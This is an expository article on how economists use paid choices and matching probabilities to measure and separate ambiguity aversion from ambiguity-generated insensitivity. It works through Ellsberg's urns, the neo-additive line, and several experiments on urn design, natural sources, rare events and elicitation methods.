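# Measuring ambiguity aversion and ambiguity-generated insensitivity with paid choices, and the problem of telling them apart

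## Why attitudes to ambiguity need two numbers

Ambiguity is uncertainty in which people do not know the probabilities of the outcomes. A bet on a roulette wheel carries risk, because the bettor can work out the chances, while a bet on a lawsuit, next summer's rainfall or a share price carries ambiguity. Many people generally dislike ambiguous bets and would accept somewhat worse odds if they knew what those odds were. Economists call this ambiguity aversion; its opposite, ambiguity seeking, also occurs. People also respond too little to differences in how likely ambiguous events are, so they value bets on unlikely and nearly certain events more similarly than their own beliefs would justify. This is called ambiguity-generated insensitivity, or a-insensitivity.

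Economists and psychologists measure both tendencies by having people choose between ambiguous bets and bets with stated odds, and paying them according to their choices. But both tendencies can produce the same choice. Someone who turns down an ambiguous bet on a likely event may dislike ambiguity or may fail to register how likely the event is, and researchers can't tell which from the refusal alone.

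### Ellsberg's two urns

The modern study of ambiguity attitudes begins with a pair of bets that Ellsberg put to colleagues and seminar audiences and described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, red and black in an undisclosed proportion. A person chooses an urn and wins $100 if a ball drawn from it is red. Then the winning colour changes to black, and the person chooses again. Most of the people Ellsberg asked chose the urn with the known proportion both times.

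Each choice makes sense alone, but no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both. Let r be the probability a person assigns to that draw. If she strictly prefers the known urn when red wins, r must be below 0.5. If she also strictly prefers it when black wins, 1 − r must be below 0.5, so r must be above 0.5. Suspicion that someone has filled the unknown urn with black balls cannot explain both choices either, because it is a good reason to avoid betting on red from that urn but an equally good reason to bet on black from it. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which is inconsistent in the same way, with the inequalities reversed.

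This was a problem for the leading theory of the time, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a consistent person always chooses as if she had attached a probability to every event. Savage himself was among those whose answers broke this rule. Ellsberg concluded that one cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately, but that the behaviour is "deliberate and orderly", which means there is something to measure.

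Fifty years later, Ellsberg complained that nearly all the research that followed his work had dealt only with aversion. He expected ambiguity seeking to be much more frequent than aversion for certain other events and payoffs (quoted in Li, Müller and colleagues, 2018, *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored*). The later evidence largely supports his expectation.

### The matching probability

Ellsberg's bets show the direction of a preference but not its size. To measure the size, one can keep the prize fixed and vary the number of winning balls in the known urn until the person no longer cares which urn the ball comes from. If this happens when 45 of the 100 balls in the known urn are winning ones, then 0.45 is the person's matching probability for drawing red from the unknown urn. The matching probability of an event E, written m(E), is the known chance of winning a prize that a person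 finds exactly as good as winning the same prize if E happens.

If the same person also gives 0.45 for black, her two matching probabilities add up to 0.90. They would add up to 1 if she treated the unknown urn like a known one. The 0.10 difference measures how much she dislikes the unknown urn.

Why not simply ask how much money people would pay for each bet? Because the answer would mix in two other things, namely how much the person values money and how she handles probabilities that she does know. Matching probabilities remove both. Write U(x) for the utility of the prize x, with U(0) = 0. Let w(p) be the weight that a known probability p receives in the person's choices, and W(E) the weight that the ambiguous event E receives. Neither weight has to equal a probability. When the person is indifferent,

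W(E) · U(x) = w(m(E)) · U(x),

and U(x) cancels, which leaves W(E) = w(m(E)). Whatever distortion she applies to known probabilities is contained in w. So if she gives an ambiguous event exactly the weight she would give to a known chance of the same size, her matching probability equals that chance, however strangely she may treat known chances. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, turned this into a theorem: matching probabilities are enough to capture a person's attitude to ambiguity. As Li and colleagues explain, the result holds for any model that values a two-outcome bet as a weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, and that class takes in most of the popular theories, among them prospect theory for gains.

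A matching probability is compared with the event's ambiguity-neutral probability, P, which is the belief that would guide the person's choices if ambiguity made no difference to them. In *Source Theory*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2023) describe P as the belief of the person's "Bayesian twin", someone with the same attitude to risk who uses her subjective probabilities as though they were objective. In Ellsberg's urn, nothing distinguishes red from black, so by symmetry each has a P of 0.5. Li and colleagues applied the same reasoning to an urn with ten possible colours, where a bet on j winning colours has P = j/10. This gave them unlikely and likely events as well as even ones. Natural events such as a rise in a stock index have no such symmetry, so researchers have to deal with beliefs they cannot observe.

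Once P is known, the sign of P − m gives the attitude to ambiguity for that event. A positive difference means that the person avoids ambiguity, because she would accept a lower known chance in place of the event, and a negative difference means that she seeks ambiguity.

### A line and its two indices

A single difference P − m describes one event. To describe a person, researchers look at how m changes as P runs from low to high, and the simplest description is a straight line:

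m = t0 + t1 · P, for P strictly between 0 and 1.

An impossible event has m = 0 and a certain event has m = 1, whatever the line does near them, and values of m that would fall below 0 or above 1 stop at those limits. Economists call this the neo-additive model. An ambiguity-neutral person has t0 = 0 and t1 = 1, so that m = P throughout. The two indices measure departures from that case:

a = 1 − t1 (insensitivity)

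b = 1 − 2 · t0 − t1 (aversion)

In the formula for a, t1 is the slope. If the slope is 1, each extra percentage point of likelihood raises the matching probability by one percentage point, and a = 0. If the slope is 0, the matching probability doesn't change with likelihood between the extremes, and a = 1. A slope above 1 gives a negative value of a, which means that the person over-responds to likelihood; this is possible but unusual.

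The formula for b is less transparent, but it can be understood from the two ends of the line. As P approaches 0, the line's height approaches t0 when it should approach 0. As P approaches 1, the line falls short of 1 by 1 − t0 − t1. The sum of these two gaps is a, and the right gap minus the left gap is b. An insensitive person who neither likes nor dislikes ambiguity overall has equal gaps at both ends, so b is 0.

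Solving for the line in terms of the indices gives an expression that is worth having at hand:

P − m = b/2 + a · (P − 1/2).

The shortfall of the matching probability therefore has two parts. One part, b/2, is the same for every event. The other depends on how far the event is from even odds and changes sign there. Raising b by 0.1 with a fixed lowers the line by 0.05 without changing its slope. Raising a with b fixed rotates the line around its midpoint, raising the left half and lowering the right. At a = 1 the line is flat, and the person values every uncertain event the same.

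Li and colleagues interpret b as motivational, a general liking or disliking of ambiguity, and a as cognitive, a limited understanding of likelihood. Baillon and colleagues also link insensitivity to how people perceive ambiguity and to their cognitive ability. These interpretations are plausible, but the algebra shows only that one index describes the height of the line and the other its slope. Whether different causes affect the two indexes is an empirical question.

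It is also worth keeping apart two uses of the line. One can believe that matching probabilities really do lie on it. Or one can take whatever matching probabilities a person gives, find the line that runs closest to them and use its height and slope as a summary. Li and colleagues calculated their indices in the second spirit, and they treated the fitting as a recoding of the data, with no statistical claim attached. They also tested which curves describe the data best. The winner was not the straight line but a curve due to Goldstein and Einhorn, in which

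m / (1 − m) = δ · (P / (1 − P))^γ,

where δ governs the height of the curve and γ its steepness. This curve, too, has two parameters, one for aversion and one for insensitivity. Li and colleagues concluded that families with two parameters are desirable for ambiguity even more than they are for risk. The case for two numbers thus does not hang on the straightness of the line.

### One person, three answers

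A person with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1 has t1 = 0.6 and t0 = 0.15, so the line is m = 0.15 + 0.6 · P. The table shows this person facing an unlikely, an even and a likely event, each of which pays a prize. The last column gives the aversion index that a researcher would report from that event alone, assuming the person is fully sensitive to likelihood. Under that assumption, b is twice the shortfall.

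| P | m | P − m | Attitude to ambiguity | b, if one assumes a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | −0.11 | seeking | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | averse | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.21 | averse | 0.42 |

When the person considers an ambiguous event 10% likely, she finds it as attractive as a known 21% chance, so she prefers it to a known 10% chance. At 90% she prefers the known chance by a wide margin. Her preference switches at P = 0.375, where the two parts of the shortfall cancel. Her attitude to ambiguity has not changed, because the same height and slope produce all three rows.

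Suppose three researchers each study this person with a single bet. The one who uses an unlikely event reports that the person seeks ambiguity. The one who uses a likely event reports an aversion more than four times as strong as the true figure. Only the researcher who uses an even bet gets b right, because P − 1/2 is then zero and a drops out of the equation. So the even bet cannot measure a. Someone with a = 0 and someone with a = 0.9 both answer 0.45 if they share b = 0.1. Ellsberg's own bets, which started the field, cannot detect insensitivity however often they are repeated, because both colours in his urn have a P of 0.5.

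A single likely event raises a different problem, because the answer to it can't separate aversion from insensitivity. An answer of 0.69 at P = 0.9 gives b/2 + 0.4 · a = 0.21, which is one equation in two unknowns. Our person satisfies it, but so does someone with no insensitivity and b = 0.42, and so does someone with no aversion and a = 0.525. The last two people would give the same answer for the likely event, but for an event with P = 0.1 the averse one would have a matching probability of 0 and the insensitive one 0.31.

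Two events on opposite sides of even odds are enough to tell aversion and insensitivity apart. For our person, the shortfalls at 0.1 and 0.9 are −0.11 and 0.21. Their sum is 0.10, which is b. Their difference is 0.32, which equals 0.8 · a, so a is 0.4. This works because adding the shortfalls cancels the part that depends on likelihood, and subtracting them cancels the constant part. It also requires that P is known for both events, that the line is a fair description, and that the person's answers contain no mistakes.

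### Where insensitivity came from

The idea is older than its application to ambiguity. In the 1990s the psychologist Amos Tversky and several co-authors were trying to explain why the same people buy lottery tickets and insurance. *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (Tversky and Wakker, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with data from an experiment in which people chose between gambles with known probabilities and various sums of cash. The median participant valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, well above its average payout of $5, but a 95% chance of $100 at only $78. Attitudes to risk reversed for losses, where people would pay $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100 but only $84 to avoid a 95% chance.

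A curved utility function for money cannot easily account for this, as Tversky and Wakker pointed out, because the pattern turns up over a wide range of payoffs. They traced it to how people weight probabilities. The weighting curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and shallow in between, so that a rise from 0% to 5%, or from 95% to 100%, has more impact than a rise from 20% to 25%. They called the property bounded subadditivity, and defined it by two inequalities that hold away from the opposite end of the scale:

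w(q) ≥ w(p + q) − w(p)

1 − w(1 − q) ≥ w(p + q) − w(p)

An increase of q in the probability of a prize has at least as much weight when it makes the prize possible, or makes it certain, as when the prize was already possible and remains uncertain. Exceptions were rare. In one cited data set, the estimates for only five of 114 people conflicted with this property.

Tversky and Fox (1995), in *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty*, extended the principle from known probabilities to events whose probabilities are unknown. Adding an event to a bet matters most when it makes an impossible prize possible or a possible prize certain, and less when the prize was already possible and remains uncertain. The neo-additive line is a crude version of the same idea. In the example above, m rises by 0.21 from an impossible event to one with P = 0.1, by 0.06 from P = 0.5 to P = 0.6, and by 0.31 from P = 0.9 to certainty.

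If people are insensitive to known probabilities as well as unknown ones, a shallow weighting curve for ambiguous events might reflect only their ordinary insensitivity to risk. To measure attitudes to ambiguity, researchers have to remove the effect of risk, and the equation W(E) = w(m(E)) shows how. They had been computing indices of height and slope from the weighting curves themselves. When they computed the same indices from matching probabilities, m(E), the weighting of known probabilities, w, dropped out, leaving the extra insensitivity that ambiguity generates. This is called a-insensitivity, where the "a" stands for "ambiguity-generated".

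Suppose somebody values a known 5% chance of $100 at $14, and also values at $14 a bet on an ambiguous event that she believes is 5% likely. She is clearly overweighting the 5% likelihood in both cases, but her matching probability for the event is 0.05. If her matching probabilities also equal her beliefs at other likelihoods, her ambiguity-generated insensitivity, a, is 0, and all her insensitivity comes from how she treats risk. If she instead valued the ambiguous bet as highly as a known 12% chance of $100, the additional 7 percentage points would be due to ambiguity.

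Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker described a-insensitivity as a tendency to treat subjective likelihoods as fifty-fifty. They found it in a large representative sample, as laboratory studies had shortly before. Baillon and colleagues describe their 2023 definition as the first complete formal one. They argue that earlier versions left the status of the boundary regions near impossibility and certainty unclear.

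### Losses turn the pattern over

For losses, the matching probability is the known chance of a loss that a person finds exactly as bad as suffering the same loss if the event happens. A high value therefore indicates ambiguity aversion, whereas for prizes it indicates ambiguity seeking. If the line stays shallow, attitudes to likely and unlikely losses should be the reverse of those for prizes. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, tested this in two experiments with bets on stock indices. Participants avoided ambiguity when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely, and they sought it when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely.

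No degree of aversion alone, or of seeking alone, can produce those four results. Models that assume a person has one uniform attitude to ambiguity were inconsistent with most of the patterns Baillon and Bleichrodt observed. Prospect theory, which allows for insensitivity and for treating gains and losses separately, fitted their data best.

According to a 2015 review of the broader literature by Trautmann and van de Kuilen, as summarised by Li and colleagues, people mostly avoid ambiguity for moderately or highly likely gains and for unlikely losses. They mostly seek it for unlikely gains and most other losses. The pattern is slightly asymmetric at even odds, where people tend to avoid ambiguity for gains and seek it for losses.

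The line from the example, m = 0.15 + 0.6 · P, reproduces this without adjustment when applied to losses. At P = 0.1 the person finds the ambiguous loss as bad as a known 21% chance of it, so she would rather face a known 10% chance. At P = 0.5 the figure is 45%, and at P = 0.9 it is 69%, so in both cases she would rather keep the ambiguity. Researchers reverse the sign of b for losses so that a positive value still means aversion. Her b is therefore −0.1 for losses and 0.1 for gains, while her a is 0.4 for both. Real people may have different lines for gains and losses, and prospect theory allows this.

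## Choosing the source of uncertainty and the events

The calculations so far assumed that P, the ambiguity-neutral probability, is known. Whether a researcher knows it depends on the source of uncertainty, which is a set of events generated by the same mechanism. If the source is artificial, such as an urn or a bag of tickets that the experimenter prepares, the researcher can often work out what a participant should believe. She usually cannot do this for a natural source, such as tomorrow's temperature, a stock index or other people's choices, so she has to measure attitudes without knowing P.

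### Symmetry, suspicion and favourite colours

With an urn, the symmetry between colours fixes P, as in the ten-colour urn where a bet on j winning colours has P = j/10. Symmetry no longer fixes P if a participant has a reason to treat winning colours differently from losing ones. One such reason is that the experimenter pays the prizes and may also have filled the urn. Suppose the experimenter names the winning colours, and an ambiguity-neutral participant suspects that the urn holds only 80% of the winning balls she would otherwise expect. For bets on one, five and nine colours, her beliefs, and therefore her matching probabilities, are 0.08, 0.40 and 0.72. A researcher who assumes beliefs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 finds the line m = 0.8 · P, and reports b = 0.2 and a = 0.2. Both values result from her distrust, although she has neither ambiguity aversion nor ambiguity-generated insensitivity.

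Ellsberg's pair of bets rules out suspicion about one fixed mix of colours in the urn as an explanation, but participants may still suspect that the experimenter will stack the urn against whichever colour they have to bet on.

Experimenters therefore commonly let participants choose the winning colour themselves. If the urn is already full when participants choose, the experimenter cannot have filled it to work against their choice. Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024) point out in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?* that a participant may still be suspicious, reasoning that most people pick red and that the experimenter knew this when filling the urn.

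Free choice can also make an ambiguity-neutral participant look ambiguity seeking. If she thinks green has a 60% chance, she will choose green and her matching probability will be 0.6. Assuming P = 0.5 then gives b = −0.2. Choosing a colour she considers lucky has the same effect. A belief that raises the matching probability for one colour lowers it for the other, so one safeguard is to have each participant bet on both colours, as Klingebiel and Zhu (2023) did in *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity*.

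### Does it matter who fills the urn?

Li, Fairley and Fenneman surveyed 69 experiments from the previous decade and distinguished four ways of producing ambiguity. Most often, the experimenter decides the urn's contents and keeps them secret, though sometimes another person does so. In a compound lottery, one random draw determines the contents and a second draw picks the ball. The last method replaces the first draw with a number from nature, such as a digit of a temperature reading.

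They then compared the methods with 233 students at two Dutch universities, about 58 per method. Each student faced an urn with two possible colours and an urn with ten, which gave bets with P = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and a prize of €15. In the temperature group, the first decimals of temperatures in cities such as Sydney and Warsaw only determined how many chips of each colour went into the urns, and students did not bet on the weather itself. Before the main tasks, every student made three direct choices between an ambiguous urn and a known urn with the same P, so the researchers could check whether the later answers agreed with these choices.

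| What determined the contents | b | a | Consistent on all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | 0.102 | 0.288 | 67% |
| Two other participants | 0.114 | 0.257 | 69% |
| Random draws (compound lottery) | 0.092 | 0.225 | 48% |
| Temperatures | 0.066 | 0.255 | 57% |

Neither index differed significantly between methods, even after the researchers excluded all inconsistent participants. They recommend the simplest method, in which the experimenter fills the urn and the participant chooses the winning colour. But with groups of this size, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. And since participants in all four groups chose their own winning colour, it doesn't show how suspicious they would have been without that choice.

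The compound lottery's consistency rate, shown in the last column, was significantly lower than those of the experimenter and participant methods, but not significantly lower than that of the temperature method. Strictly speaking, the compound lottery also involves risk rather than ambiguity, because a student can average over the first draw and work out that each of two colours has a 50% chance. If she did this, both of her indices would be zero. The group's indices were still close to those for the other methods, perhaps because people dislike complexity as well as ambiguity.

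The reported averages are not quite consistent. In the experimenter group, the mean shortfalls P − m were −0.158, 0.038 and 0.172 for the three likelihoods. A line through these has b = 0.03 and a = 0.41, but the reported values are b = 0.102 and a = 0.288. They should match, because averaging before or after fitting should make no difference. The same calculation for the other groups gives b between 0 and 0.05 and a between 0.35 and 0.38. The methods still look alike, but the values of a and b in the table are less certain than three decimals suggest.

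Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, sees a deeper problem than cheating in the normal Ellsberg experiment: somebody else knows what is in the urn, and it is often sensible to avoid a bet against someone better informed. Chen therefore had participants create the ambiguity for each other. Each person sent one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to everyone else, and then chose between betting on a fair coin and betting on the symbol that most of the others had sent. In 14 of 16 sessions, with 418 people in all, the ambiguous bets were more popular. Participants were not paid for stating their valuations of the bets accurately, but a later version with paid choices gave the same result.

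This is weaker evidence against ambiguity aversion than it looks, because participants could bet on whichever symbol they thought more common. In the first experiment, they tended to bet on the one they had sent. As Chen acknowledges, someone who thinks her own symbol has a 60% chance should prefer betting on it to betting on a coin toss, even if she mildly dislikes ambiguity. When Li, Fairley and Fenneman let two participants fill the urns and measured the size of the preference, aversion did not disappear.

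In another test, reported in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, Oechssler and Roomets (2014) filled their urn using an irregular Galton box, a sloping board on which balls bounce between nails. Student volunteers had hammered in the nails without knowing the purpose, so not even the experimenters knew the odds. Ambiguity aversion was about as common as in a control test designed to arouse suspicion. Distrust can thus inflate b, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

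### Natural events

A researcher who wants to know why people avoid shares may learn more from bets on a stock index than from bets on coloured balls, and cannot rig the index. But symmetry no longer justifies assuming that subjects consider the events equally likely, so the researcher has to choose events for which the unknown beliefs cancel out of the ambiguity indices.

The experimenter still has some advantage in information. Chen notes that participants betting on a city's temperature may assume that the experimenter has looked up the historical records. Participants also know more about some sources than others, and this changes their attitudes. Heath and Tversky (1991) found that people preferred betting on subjects they felt competent in to betting on chance devices they considered equally likely to pay, but preferred the chance device where they felt incompetent.

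Klingebiel and Zhu varied the amount of information directly, by showing participants samples of balls drawn from covered urns. They measured the remaining ambiguity as the variance of the unknown probability of red. With no sample, and every proportion equally likely, the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. After n draws of which y are red, it is

(y + 1)(n − y + 1) / ((n + 2)² (n + 3)),

which for five red balls in ten draws comes to 0.019. Participants disliked the urns more when this variance was high, and many who avoided the most ambiguous urns liked the least ambiguous ones. A low b for a natural source may therefore mean only that people know something about it.

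### Six natural sources and an urn

In *Testing Source Influence on Ambiguity Reaction*, Lotito, Maffioletti and Santoni (2024) asked whether a person's b and a are the same across sources. They assigned 133 students in Rome to bets on new Covid-19 cases, the interest rate spread of government bonds or football matches. Each student faced an Italian and a French version of their assigned topic, and an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that were yellow or blue in unknown proportion. The prize was €15.

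For each source, the researchers divided the possible outcomes into three events. Italian Covid-19 cases on 5 May 2022, for example, could be below 40,757, between 40,757 and 59,230, or higher. Students gave matching probabilities for each event and for each combination of two events. The table shows the medians that Lotito and colleagues report.

| Topic | b: France | b: Italy | b: urn | a: France | a: Italy | a: urn |
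|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Interest spread | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Football | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Students were more averse to the urn than to the natural events, but the difference was significant only in the interest spread and football groups, not in the Covid-19 group. In every group, they were less sensitive to likelihood for the natural events than for the urn. Lotito and colleagues call the evidence partial for aversion (b) and strong for insensitivity (a).

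The evidence that *a* differs between sources seems weaker. For football, no pair of sources differed significantly in *a*. The difference appeared in a test for a specified ranking of the three sources. The researchers had based that ranking on the same medians they were testing, which makes a significant result too likely.

Another problem is that the urn's red balls have a known chance of 30 in 90. Two of its six bets, on red and on "yellow or blue", therefore involve no ambiguity, and a participant who answers them correctly shows no aversion or insensitivity there. Both indices are averages over three pairs of an event and its complement, so the red pair lowers each index by a third. Multiplying the urn's mean values by 1.5 roughly corrects for this. Mean a for the urn then rises from 0.37 to 0.55 in the Covid-19 group, between the French and Italian values of 0.64 and 0.46. In the football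 group it rises from 0.31 to 0.46, slightly above both natural sources. The urn keeps a lower a only in the interest spread group, at 0.33 against 0.43 and 0.42. The correction makes the difference in b larger, so the finding that people dislike the urn more than the natural events is the safer of the two.

Familiarity did not have a simple effect. Students said they knew more about the Italian versions of all three topics, yet for football their median a was higher for Italy than for France. *Measuring natural source dependence* (Gutierrez and Kemel, 2024) compared local and foreign temperatures, and the approval ratings of local and foreign leaders. Lotito and colleagues summarise its results as showing that people reacted less strongly to ambiguity when the source was familiar. Other studies they review found that b is similar across natural sources while a varies. A b measured with an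 urn is a poor predictor of how someone will treat shares, and an a measured for one natural source may not apply to another.

### Very unlikely events

Many ambiguous events that matter in practice, such as a house fire, are rare, which is a reason to include rare events in the bets. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, did this with 99 students in Rotterdam. A bag held an unknown number of tickets, each marked with a number from 1 to 200. Each student picked six numbers and then bet on sets of one to six of them, and on the complements of those sets. If all numbers are equally likely, the sets have probabilities from 0.5% to 3%.

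People may not think carefully about a 0.5% chance of €15, so the stakes were high. One group could win €300, and another received €300 at the start and could lose it. A student had a 6% chance that one of her choices would count. The researchers filled the bag before the students picked their numbers, to prevent suspicion. They also avoided assuming that each number had a P of 0.5%, since students may have picked numbers they considered likely. They compared matching probabilities only with one another, using the index

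m(E) + m(F) − m(E or F),

where E and F cannot both happen. The index is zero for an ambiguity-neutral person whatever she believes. It is positive if an event weighs more alone than as part of a larger event.

Its medians were positive throughout, at 0.15 to 0.45 percentage points for gains and 0.75 to 0.95 for losses. These are large relative to the chance of a single number, which is about 0.5%. A corresponding index for nearly certain events, which compares removing an event from certainty with removing it from something less than certain, had medians of 0.65 to 1.55 points. Aversion was weak by comparison, since the median matching probabilities of an event and its complement added up to 100% in most cases.

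About a third of the students were close to ambiguity-neutral at both ends of the scale, and no group neglected rare events. Roughly a tenth had index values around 5 points. These values are a poor measure of the true size of the effect because the highest known chance on offer was 5.5%. Anyone who preferred the ambiguous bet even to that chance was assigned a matching probability of 5.5%, however high her real one was.

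What does this do to a straight-line summary? On the line m = t0 + t1 · P, the index for unlikely events equals t0, since

(t0 + t1 · P(E)) + (t0 + t1 · P(F)) − (t0 + t1 · (P(E) + P(F))) = t0.

In the same way, the index for nearly certain events equals 1 − t0 − t1. The two indices are the gaps at the ends of the line, and their sum is a. In one of the comparisons for gains, the median indices were 0.45 and 0.75 percentage points, which gives a = 0.012. By this measure, the typical student would seem almost perfectly sensitive to likelihood. Yet experiments with moderate likelihoods regularly find an a of 0.2 or more. Different people took part, and the narrow range of known chances may have kept answers low, but the difference is too large to ignore. It probably arises because matching probabilities climb steeply over the first few percentage points and then flatten out, rather than jumping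 to t0 as soon as an event becomes possible, and a straight line cannot reproduce that shape.

Mixing rare and moderate events can therefore distort both indices. Suppose the person from the earlier table, who has a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, also gives 0.015 at P = 0.005 and 0.975 at P = 0.995. A line fitted to all five answers has a = 0.18 and b = 0.06, even though only the selection of events has changed and her attitudes have not.

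### Picking the events

A bet on an event and a bet on its complement are enough to measure b. To measure a as well with a natural source, the designer has to divide the possibilities into at least three events. The number of events may affect the answers. Lotito and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which attitudes moved from ambiguity aversion towards ambiguity seeking as the number of events rose from two to four. A comparison between sources should therefore use the same number of events for each.

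The likelihoods should also average 0.5. On the line, the average shortfall is b/2 plus a times the amount by which the average P exceeds 0.5. With P at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, that amount is zero, and b is twice the average shortfall. With P at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a person with a = 0.4 and no aversion would have an average shortfall of 0.08, which a researcher who ignored insensitivity would report as b = 0.16. For natural events, the designer can only aim for an average of 0.5, for instance by using past data to set limits that make three events about equally likely. Participants may disagree with those data. Most people may think a draw in a match is quite possible, while a fan who is sure her team will win thinks it nearly impossible, which puts her answers in the steep region near the end of the scale.

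The straight line is a safer assumption for events with probabilities away from 0 and 1, but these events require more precise answers. If an answer error changes the difference between two matching probabilities by 0.05, it changes *a* by about 0.06 when the events have P = 0.1 and 0.9, but by 0.15 when they have P = 1/3 and 2/3.

The wording of the events also matters. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu also offered a bet on any number from 1 to 100 except one the student had chosen. Many students seem to have misunderstood it, and the answers varied so much that the researchers dropped the whole set of questions on moderately likely events.

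## Finding a matching probability from paid choices

After choosing the events, a researcher finds the known chance of winning at which each participant values a bet with that chance exactly as much as a bet on an event. The researcher usually offers the two bets side by side several times, changing only the known chance, and sees where the participant's preference switches. Any one of these choices may determine her earnings, so she has a reason to take each one seriously.

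### Choice lists

Henkel (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, asked 126 participants, almost all of them students, to bet on changes in temperature from one day to the next. One event, for instance, was a fall of more than 1.8°C. For each event, participants filled in a list of choices. Option A paid €10 if the event happened, and option B paid €10 with a known chance, which rose from 0% in the first row to 100% in the last, in steps of five percentage points. Part of a completed list might look like this:

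| Known chance of €10 in option B | Participant's choice |
|---|---|
| 25% | A |
| 30% | A |
| 35% | B |
| 40% | B |

This participant prefers the event to a 30% chance but not to a 35% chance. Her matching probability lies in between, and Henkel took the midpoint, 0.325. Participants clicked where they wanted to switch, and the computer filled in the other rows. This saves time, but it also prevents participants from switching back and forth, which would have been a useful sign of confusion or carelessness.

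The midpoint can be wrong by up to 2.5 percentage points. For an even event, where b is twice the shortfall, this can make b wrong by up to 0.05. An ambiguity-neutral person who considers an event 50% likely doesn't care which bet she gets in the 50% row, but she has to choose one. If she chooses the ambiguous bet, the researcher records m = 0.525 and b = −0.05; if she chooses the known one, the researcher records m = 0.475 and b = 0.05. Such errors partly average out in a large group, unless most people break ties the same way.

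A more serious problem is that the list itself may influence the answers. People who are unsure where to switch may pick a row near the middle. On a list from 0% to 100%, someone who always switches at the midpoint has m = 0.5 for every event, which gives a = 1 and b = 0. She looks completely insensitive to likelihood, but her answers may reflect only how she fills in lists. A weaker tendency has a smaller effect. If an ambiguity-neutral participant moves each answer a fifth of the way towards 50%, her line becomes m = 0.1 + 0.8 · P, so a = 0.2 and b stays at 0.

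Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu saw no obvious sign of this middle bias in their data on rare events, but they checked two of their weakest results for gains in an online experiment that showed participants one choice at a time instead of a list, so there was no middle row. The median index for unlikely events fell from 0.15 to 0.05 percentage points and was only marginally different from zero. The index for nearly certain events fell from 0.75 to 0.55 and remained clearly positive. The lists may therefore have exaggerated the insensitivity somewhat, but they did not create all of it.

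### Chained choices

The alternative to a list is to let each choice determine the next. In *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025) used this method with a representative panel of the Dutch population. They chose it because they expected single choices to be easier to understand than a list. Respondents could win €20 by betting on the Dutch stock index, for example on whether €1,000 invested in it would be worth more than €1,100 after six months. They first chose between this kind of bet and a lottery with a 50% chance of winning. The next lottery had a higher chance of winning if they chose the index and a lower chance if they chose the lottery.

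A respondent might choose the lottery when its chance of winning is 50%, the bet on the index when that chance is 30%, and the lottery again when it is 40%. Her matching probability is then between 30% and 40%, and the researcher records the midpoint, 35%. In the Dutch survey, three or four choices per event narrowed the matching probability to an interval 1 to 10 percentage points wide.

Each chained choice can at best halve the remaining interval, so three choices narrow it to 12.5 points and four to about 6 if the intervals are equally wide. Five choices are enough to match the precision of Henkel's 21 rows. The saving in time is proportionally smaller, because a list takes only one click once the participant has found her switching point. Henkel's participants completed 24 lists and answered questions about their beliefs in about 40 minutes. The Dutch respondents made 21 to 28 choices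 per survey, but their answers were less precise. For an even event, a matching probability known only to lie between 0.40 and 0.50 is compatible with any b from 0 to 0.2.

Chained choices also carry mistakes forward. If a respondent with a matching probability of 0.60 takes the lottery at 50% by mistake, all the later lotteries for that event have chances below 50%. Even if she makes no more mistakes, the researcher will record a matching probability below 0.50. A mistake in the last choice moves the result by only about one step. With a 5% risk of a mistake in each choice, about 19% of chains of four choices will contain at least one. People probably make most of their mistakes when the two bets are almost equally attractive, and these mistakes distort the result less. A wrong click in a list can also distort a result, but Henkel's participants saw all the rows and could correct their choices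 before confirming.

### Why money and attitudes to risk cancel

Both methods depend on the cancellation that makes matching probabilities useful in the first place. The earlier derivation assumed that the loser gets nothing, but this isn't necessary. Let both bets pay x to a winner and some smaller amount y to a loser. At the point of indifference,

W(E) · U(x) + (1 − W(E)) · U(y) = w(m) · U(x) + (1 − w(m)) · U(y),

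which simplifies to

(W(E) − w(m)) · (U(x) − U(y)) = 0.

The participant prefers x to y, so the second factor is not zero. The first factor must therefore be zero, which means W(E) = w(m). This equality does not depend on the amounts of money or the shape of U.

An ambiguous event has weight w_S(P), where w_S, called the source function, is the weighting curve for that source of uncertainty. If w is the weighting curve for known probabilities, then w(m) = w_S(P), and m = P whenever the two curves coincide. The theorem of Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker in *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* uses this reasoning.

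Baillon and colleagues give an example with real data, using curves that Abdellaoui, Baillon, Placido and Wakker estimated in 2011 for one participant, who bet on the French stock index and on known chances:

w_S(P) = exp(−1.14 · (−ln P)^0.15)

w(p) = exp(−1.06 · (−ln p)^0.47)

Calculating the weights and matching probabilities at three likelihoods gives the following values.

| Likelihood | Weight if ambiguous, w_S | Weight if known, w | Matching probability, m |
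|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

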